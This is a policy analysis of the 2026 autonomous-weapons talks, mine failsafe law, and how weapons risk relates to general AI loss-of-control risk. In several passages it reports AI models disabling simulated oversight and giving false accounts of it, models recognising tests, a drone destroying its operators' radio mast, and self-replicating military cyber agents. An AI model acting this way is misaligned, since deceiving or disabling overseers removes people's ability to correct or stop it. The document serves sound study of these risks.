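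States disagree most about what human control requires. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Türkiye gave its own reading of the adopted text, recorded in the United Nations transcript. It does not accept that references to judgement and control create new legal standards, or that they require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. Self-protection functions can endanger a weapon's own side, as in the Tornado shootdown.

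In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch criticised the part on testing, training and legal reviews because its opening words describe these measures as additional to states' legal obligations. Many states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and the organisation feared that the phrase would give the whole part less weight.

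### Mines: a failsafe that is already law

The convention already requires a failsafe in one kind of weapon that acts without an operator. In 1996, states amended its protocol on mines. The amended version sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- Within 30 days, no more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct.
- After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. Each mine therefore needs a backup that deactivates it, for instance a battery that runs out and without which it can't explode.

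If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days but no more than ten may still work after 120. Let b be the probability that the backup fails in a mine that has not destroyed itself. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines, then

0.1 × b ≤ 0.001

so b can't exceed 1%. The backup is a good failsafe because a battery that dies early only makes the mine harmless sooner.

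Armies may lay anti-personnel mines without these features by hand, but only in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. They must clear the area before abandoning it. So the protocol requires either an automatic failsafe or continued human supervision. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", much like the September text on autonomous weapons.

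The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine all joined the amended protocol, which is evidence that major military powers can accept a numerical reliability standard for a failsafe, even in a forum that works by consensus. Negotiators could write a similar rule for loitering munitions, for example that no more than one in 1,000 may still be armed an hour after its mission ends. A manufacturer could test this by running the timers of several thousand fuzes.

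Such a rule would deal with lost and leftover weapons, but not with an attack on the wrong target during the mission. A mine's timer works regardless of its surroundings, but a limit on mistaken attacks would depend on the terrain, the enemy and the number of friendly vehicles nearby. States could still use the other half of the mine protocol as a model and require people to keep supervising any weapon that can't meet the technical standard.

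The precedent also shows that governments dissatisfied with a consensus agreement can negotiate a stricter one elsewhere. After the 1996 rules, a group of them left the convention's process and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, the Ottawa treaty of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### November 2026: "elaborate", not "negotiate"

The review conference opened on 16 November with very different proposals for what the expert group should do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a compromise from Elmer Schialer of Peru, the chair-designate of one of the conference's committees. The table compares his proposal with the other main proposals and the result.

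| Proposal | Instrument | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express/AFP, 2026) quotes the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying members had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate instead.

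日本時事新聞 reports that, under the final document, the expert group must produce an instrument by consensus that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will also consider whether the laws need further development. In its 2028 report, it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

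This is an advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. But the group must also agree its report by consensus, so one state can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, just as it could have in 2026. Members couldn't even agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

The US argued that a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changes and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. This position has been fairly stable, as Washington had proposed a non-binding code five years earlier, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

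Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news site. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the US and Russia among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the outcome.

Few countries openly oppose negotiations. In New York on 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. The US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Ukraine did not vote against, although jamming gives it a strong reason to want drones that can attack without a link to an operator.

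China has long been willing to ban only a narrow group of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it listed five features of "unacceptable" weapons: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover very little, since few armies want a weapon they can't stop.

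Fewer countries appear to want a binding treaty than cast the 163 votes. By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Jurist describes these as countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 were members of the convention and it decided by vote, they would still be a large majority of the 128 countries that could vote.

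The seven countries that had proposed a quick treaty wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, not in another round of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", while the Swiss government called it a "significant step forward". If the US and Russia keep their positions, the convention is unlikely to produce a binding protocol in 2028, and countries that want binding rules may have to negotiate them outside the convention, as countries did for landmines.

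### Protecting civilians, soldiers and operators

The Geneva texts are mainly about civilians because they build on the laws of war. Those laws also give enemy soldiers some protection, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but they contain almost no rules about killing one's own troops by mistake. The December 2025 draft never mentions friendly forces. Its closest passage covers interfaces and training intended partly to reduce "unintended engagements", a phrase broad enough to include fratricide.

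A drone that stays in its area and stops on time is less likely to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. But restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature could protect civilians without doing much for soldiers. Suppose an area contains ten enemy tanks, ten identical friendly tanks and 80 civilian cars. A drone that attacks only tanks spares every car, but half of its possible targets are friendly. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down in 2003 were friendly aircraft, and they were also military objectives by nature.

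The December draft has even less on misdirection. Under the 2019 principles, states should consider protection against hacking and false data when they develop or buy such weapons, but the draft has no equivalent and doesn't mention authenticated commands or IFF. Its limits on area also offer little protection against spoofing.

Loss of control appears in the text only as a problem of predicting and limiting a weapon's effects. The closest provision forbids a weapon to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement. This would apply to a weapon that, during a mission, learned to attack a new type of vehicle. It might not apply to a weapon that kept the same list of targets but gradually accepted weaker evidence for identifying them, unless the required level of certainty was also a mission parameter.

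The provision also doesn't address the incentive in Colonel Hamilton's story, because a drone that had learned in training to destroy the radio mast could do so on its first mission without learning anything new. Operators couldn't deactivate the drone if it had destroyed their means of sending the order. A rule to prevent this would have to cover how designers reward a weapon during training, but the December draft applies its measures to "design, development, and use" without mentioning rewards.

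General AI risk has begun to enter the debate around the talks. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC, in its November statement, argued for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, citing signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users.

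## Why these weapons are debated apart from general AI risk

Governments and researchers mostly handle autonomous weapons and general AI risk separately, but the ICRC connected them when it cited signs of AI escaping its developers' control as a reason to ban some weapons. Diplomats and defence officials deal with autonomous weapons, while AI companies, safety institutes and civilian regulators deal with general AI risk, the risk that highly capable, general-purpose AI systems escape human control or cause a catastrophe. This division suits a weapon like Harpy, which dives at radars on a stored list, much better than it suits an AI model that drafts emails for one customer and target lists for another.

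### What the civilian rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company (Article 2(3), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Negotiators settled the clause only in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law.

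Lawmakers gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. They cited the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*).

The Act's exclusion depends on how a system is used, whatever it was designed for. The end of the recital, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, exempts even a civilian or police system when someone uses it for military purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* leaves out this case when it describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or security purposes. If a police force and an army buy the same face-recognition software, the Act covers the police's use of it but not the army's, although any defect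 would be in both copies.

Major reports on AI risk have a similar gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international assessment, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It covers "general-purpose AI" and, within that, "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". It has chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, but none on autonomous weapons. But its definition of general-purpose AI doesn't exclude weapons. Bengio and colleagues count some robot-control models as general-purpose, so a drone that ran such a model would contain the technology they assess.

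*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls military risks "an important part of AI safety governance" but states that it "does not examine frontier AI in military settings". The report also rates how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. Because it leaves out military uses, a country could rate well without having any rules for AI in weapons.

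AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how four companies treat loss of control. xAI's two main categories of risk are loss of control and malicious use, and it measures tendencies such as deception. Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control, and Meta considers failures in its ability to understand and oversee a model. The South Korean company NAVER reviews a model's capabilities after each major improvement.

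Such checks can show what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but not whether an army should connect it to a missile. Anthropic tried to settle that question through its contract with the Pentagon.

According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, governments discuss autonomous weapons in the Geneva expert group, and military AI more broadly at the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits. Software that recommends targets to a commander may therefore be discussed in a different forum from a drone that selects its own targets, even if both run the same model.

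### Danger on purpose and danger by mistake

The most obvious reason for treating autonomous weapons separately is that their makers intend them to do harm. In a 2015 taxonomy, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the routes to dangerous AI by cause and by whether they occur before or after deployment. People can make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment can make it dangerous, or it can become dangerous independently. Autonomous weapons belong to the category of systems that people make dangerous on purpose before deployment.

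Researchers who study general AI risk have to explain how an AI could develop a harmful goal that nobody wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Harpy's goal needs no such explanation because engineers specified it.

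The two problems also have different solutions. Making every AI system pursue exactly the goal its owner intended would remove much of the risk of losing control. It would also make autonomous weapons more reliable, but it wouldn't protect the people their owners meant to kill. Preventing that harm requires laws, treaties or a commander who decides not to attack.

Weapons built to cause harm can also cause it by accident, though. The Patriot that shot down a British Tornado was meant to destroy missiles and hit the aircraft by mistake. A learned target classifier can fail in the same way as the coin-collecting agent, as in the story of the network that recognised tanks by the weather. Research on general AI risk also covers some deliberate harm. Bengio and colleagues, for example, consider people who might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Both subjects therefore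 include intended and unintended harm, and a weapon hitting its own side is an example of unintended harm.

### Fewer assumptions

In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the risk from autonomous weapons "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" than the risk from superintelligence, and they therefore expect the danger from these weapons sooner.

Three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out for losing control of an AI system help explain why autonomous weapons are debated separately. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Designers build the harmful tendency into an autonomous weapon, and the army that deploys it provides the opportunity. The capability can be modest, since a 1940s torpedo could already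 find a ship by its noise.

The danger that most concerns Simmons-Edler and colleagues doesn't involve a malfunction at all. If machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a war loses fewer of its own people, so war costs it less politically. Suppose autonomous weapons reduce the deaths in an average war by 40%. Total deaths will still rise if the number of wars increases by more than two thirds, because

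0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1

Better engineering can't solve this problem and may make it worse, since more capable weapons can replace more soldiers. However, the argument depends on how leaders behave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues support it with historical comparisons and don't measure whether autonomous weapons have already caused any wars.

A risk that depends on fewer assumptions is easier to establish but not necessarily larger. A 50% chance of 10,000 deaths means 5,000 expected deaths, whereas a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths means a million. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The argument from fewer assumptions is a good reason to act on weapons now, but it doesn't show that they deserve more attention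 overall.

The claim that autonomous weapons are real while loss of control is hypothetical has also become weaker. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape control in a lasting way. But they also reported laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of it. In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported security incidents that *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites as cases of lost control. Neither was a catastrophe, but researchers no longer have to rely entirely on thought experiments.

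### Existing law and empty fuel tanks

The EU's lawmakers had a reasonable case for leaving these weapons to international law rather than the AI Act. Armies already have commanders who answer for attacks, lawyers who review weapons and rules about whom they may kill. The European Commission gives software that screens job applications as an example of what the AI Act regulates, and rules written for such software would be a poor fit for missiles.

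But the laws of war mostly concern the conduct of an attack. They prohibit strikes on civilians, but they don't specify how many tests a retrained model needs or how to check whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models increasingly recognise tests, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find before deployment. A weapon containing such a model would have the same problem, and military lawyers couldn't solve it alone.

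Dubber and Lazar (2025) also point out, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, that a physical weapon that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. If 100 drones carried two missiles each and hit 60% of the time, the harm would be terrible, but they could make only about 120 hits before someone had to rearm them.

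This argument works best when people know that something has gone wrong. If a drone keeps attacking friendly trucks and its records list them as enemy trucks, its crew may go on refuelling and rearming it. The limit also applies only to the weapon's own attacks, not to other people's responses, so a short accident could still start a war.

### Weapons without a fuel tank

Dubber and Lazar mainly discuss an autonomous military AI agent that would plan and carry out cyberattacks. It would need no ammunition and might copy itself to other computers. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one, but they argued in 2025 that most of the components already existed, at least as prototypes. They regarded reliable planning as the main missing part.

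Copying changes what a failsafe has to achieve. Suppose that each copy of an agent produces one more copy a day, after which defenders find and remove a share r of all the copies. The number of copies is then multiplied each day by

2 × (1 − r)

If defenders remove 40% of the copies each day, the number still grows by a fifth daily, so one copy becomes about 240 after 30 days. If they remove 60%, the number shrinks, but a few missed copies could start the growth again. Defenders of a base under drone attack only need to hold out until the drones run out of fuel or ammunition, whereas waiting here gives the copies time to multiply.

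Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **The agent would be too fragile.** AI systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow fixed protocols, so an agent has less to interpret than a drone's camera does. Two much simpler malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017.
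- **It would be too big to hide.** Large AI models take up a lot of space, and moving them creates traffic. But attackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without prompt detection.
- **States could ban it.** Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, because a state that reveals its methods of attack makes them useless, and software spreads more easily than nuclear material.

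The first two replies show that such an agent is possible, but not that it would work well. Simple malicious programs spread widely because they were small and needed no planning, and a large AI model lacks both advantages. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running one model across many distant computers would be slow and difficult, though they expect engineers to overcome this.

They also argue that AI safety researchers describe loss of control too vaguely, while specialists in military ethics concentrate on physical weapons and neglect loss of control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, leave cyberwarfare out of their 2024 paper because they consider its effects distinct. A military cyber agent can therefore fall outside both the civilian rules and much of the debate on autonomous weapons.

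Some of the defences Dubber and Lazar recommend would be useful whichever community took responsibility. Operators of power and water systems could divide their networks into separate sections, keep manual controls and store important records offline. None of these measures depends on making the agent itself safe.

### When armies use general models

The case for separation also depends on armies using narrow, purpose-built software. Many still do, but in a later paper, from 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two military systems built on language models, Scale AI's Defense Llama in the United States and the Chinese military's ChatBIT. They classify both as command-and-control systems and describe them as demonstrations. They warn that rushing to adapt general models for military use could lead armies to deploy them too early, especially in classified settings, where outside researchers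 can't look for faults.

Kempkey and colleagues examine whether smaller wars could increase this pressure. They include civil wars, proxy wars and any other conflict that isn't fought directly between great powers. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways in which such wars could make people more likely to lose control of an advanced AI system:

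1. An army that fears defeat may deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly.
2. A government that has lost officials and officers may let AI do their work, giving it secret information and the power to issue orders.
3. Outsiders may be unable to see a failure in a war zone, work out that AI caused it or reach the computers to shut them down.

They also give a plausible counterargument to each. Commanders may prefer slower, more reliable systems because an unpredictable weapon could lose them the war. AI could help a weakened government keep better records and leave people in charge, and satellite images could make war zones easier to observe. They don't know whether small wars would add much to the pressure that competition between AI developers already creates.

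Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and don't estimate its probability. All three routes require the warring parties to obtain AI capable enough to escape control. They conclude that the question needs more research, which is all the evidence supports.

Armies might also try to develop more general AI themselves. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes the US Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a ten-year, $1 billion attempt to build full machine intelligence. The initiative fell short of its goals, but it shows that armies don't always limit themselves to narrow tools. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that a superintelligent AI created by a defence project might develop faster than others but with distorted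 values. Their argument is theoretical, and the leading general models now come from commercial companies, so an army is more likely to adapt one of those than to start from scratch.

Putting a general model in charge of weapons would also give it more opportunity to do harm. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that controls armed drones scores high on all three. It would also have the knowledge of operators and vetoes that it would need to rebel.

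An army can increase the risk from a model without changing the model, by putting it in control of weapons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that a capable model has a tendency to resist its operators in some situations. If it would find an opportunity to do serious harm in 1 in 100 ordinary office deployments, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If it would find one in half of all deployments as a weapon controller, the chance of both is 1 in 200, or 50 times as high.

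### Would a dangerous AI need drones?

One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system wouldn't need purpose-built weapons. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help a system escape control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to copy itself, and having a weapon isn't one of them. A system good enough at all seven might persuade people to act for it or take over existing equipment, in which case banning autonomous weapons would do little to stop it.

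This reply applies to very capable systems. A less capable one might be unable to persuade a general or seize a factory, but it could do great harm if an army had already given it control of 1,000 armed drones. Limits on autonomous weapons would therefore help most against systems that are capable enough to resist their operators but not to find other means of attack.

Modest weapons could also kill large numbers of people without any AI escaping control. Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for small anti-personnel drones that cost $100 each, each kill one person and succeed half the time. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to cover delivery:

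200,000 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

At the same rate, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford. Maas and colleagues use a million deaths across several regions of the world as their threshold for a global catastrophe.

They still think drone swarms are unlikely to reach this threshold soon, mainly because of doubts about production. They cite a 2019 forecast that armies worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Russia alone launched more than 2,500 drones at Ukraine in November 2024, so the forecast is a poor guide to what a country at war can produce, although it probably counted larger, reusable aircraft. About five million consumer drones were sold in 2020, so two million is not impossible.

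Their other reasons have held up better. An attacker would still have to deliver the drones and overcome defences, and countries that want to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons. Turchin thought drones would have to cost less than $1 each before swarms became a catastrophic risk. Maas and colleagues accept that swarms could kill large numbers of people in a city, and they call for more research on their use in genocide or internal repression, where the victims may have no defences. They consider AI in nuclear command a much more likely route to a global catastrophe.

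### The two risks compared

| | Autonomous weapons | General AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | People write it as rules or train it with a reward | Training produces an unintended goal, or someone deliberately gives the system a harmful one |
| Capability required | Finding a target and reaching it | For loss of control, evading oversight, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown; for misuse, less |
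| Evidence so far | Combat use and accidental deaths, though outsiders often can't confirm who or what chose the target | Documented misuse, laboratory tests and some security incidents, but no lasting loss of control |
| Who is harmed | Enemy forces by design; civilians and the weapon's own side, often by mistake | Potentially anyone, and in the worst case everyone |
| Main failsafe | Limits on targets, time and area, with an operator's veto where the link allows one | Testing before release, monitoring, and limits on access and permissions |
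| Responsible institution | Defence ministries, and the Geneva talks between states | AI companies, safety institutes and civilian regulators |

The comparison fits weapons with narrow objectives best. Engineers can check whether Harpy's stored list includes friendly radars. Research on deceptive AI wouldn't help with that check, and a safety institute could add little to what an army's own engineers can do. It makes sense to debate these weapons separately, because diplomats can agree on limits for them without first resolving what superintelligence might do.

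Specialised systems built with machine learning, such as the software that won DARPA's simulated dogfights, are harder to separate from general AI risk. Their training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, though rebellion isn't the main concern. Defence ministries can keep responsibility for these systems if they borrow testing methods from AI researchers.

A general model used as a weapon controller fits neither column. Its objective would combine the army's orders with whatever tendencies it acquired in training, so people would have specified only part of it. Limits on time and area would still restrict when and where its drones could attack, but they wouldn't stop it from giving its operator misleading information. Responsibility would also be divided, because neither the company that trained the model nor the army that used it could assess the whole weapon without the other's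 information.

Chin and colleagues connect the subjects more broadly by defining control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it. The Patriot crew wanted to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft, so it had lost control when it fired at the Tornado, even though the battery carried out every command. The definition is useful for investigating accidents because it directs attention to failed sensors and lack of time. It is too broad for deciding which institution should regulate what, because it also covers a farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook.

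The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposes a more practical test. It would require extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if the system only gives advice. This test would cover a language model that recommends targets, which the Pentagon's 2023 directive leaves out, and would exclude Harpy. It might still miss a military cyber agent that attacked a water system, since nobody would have instructed the agent to use lethal force.

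General models also make it harder to keep civilian AI out of a war. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how this applies to a data centre that runs the same model for hospitals and an army. They want states to agree on an answer, and universities and companies to separate their civilian and military work. Separating the work would protect civilian researchers, but it could prevent them from learning about faults that the military finds in a shared model.
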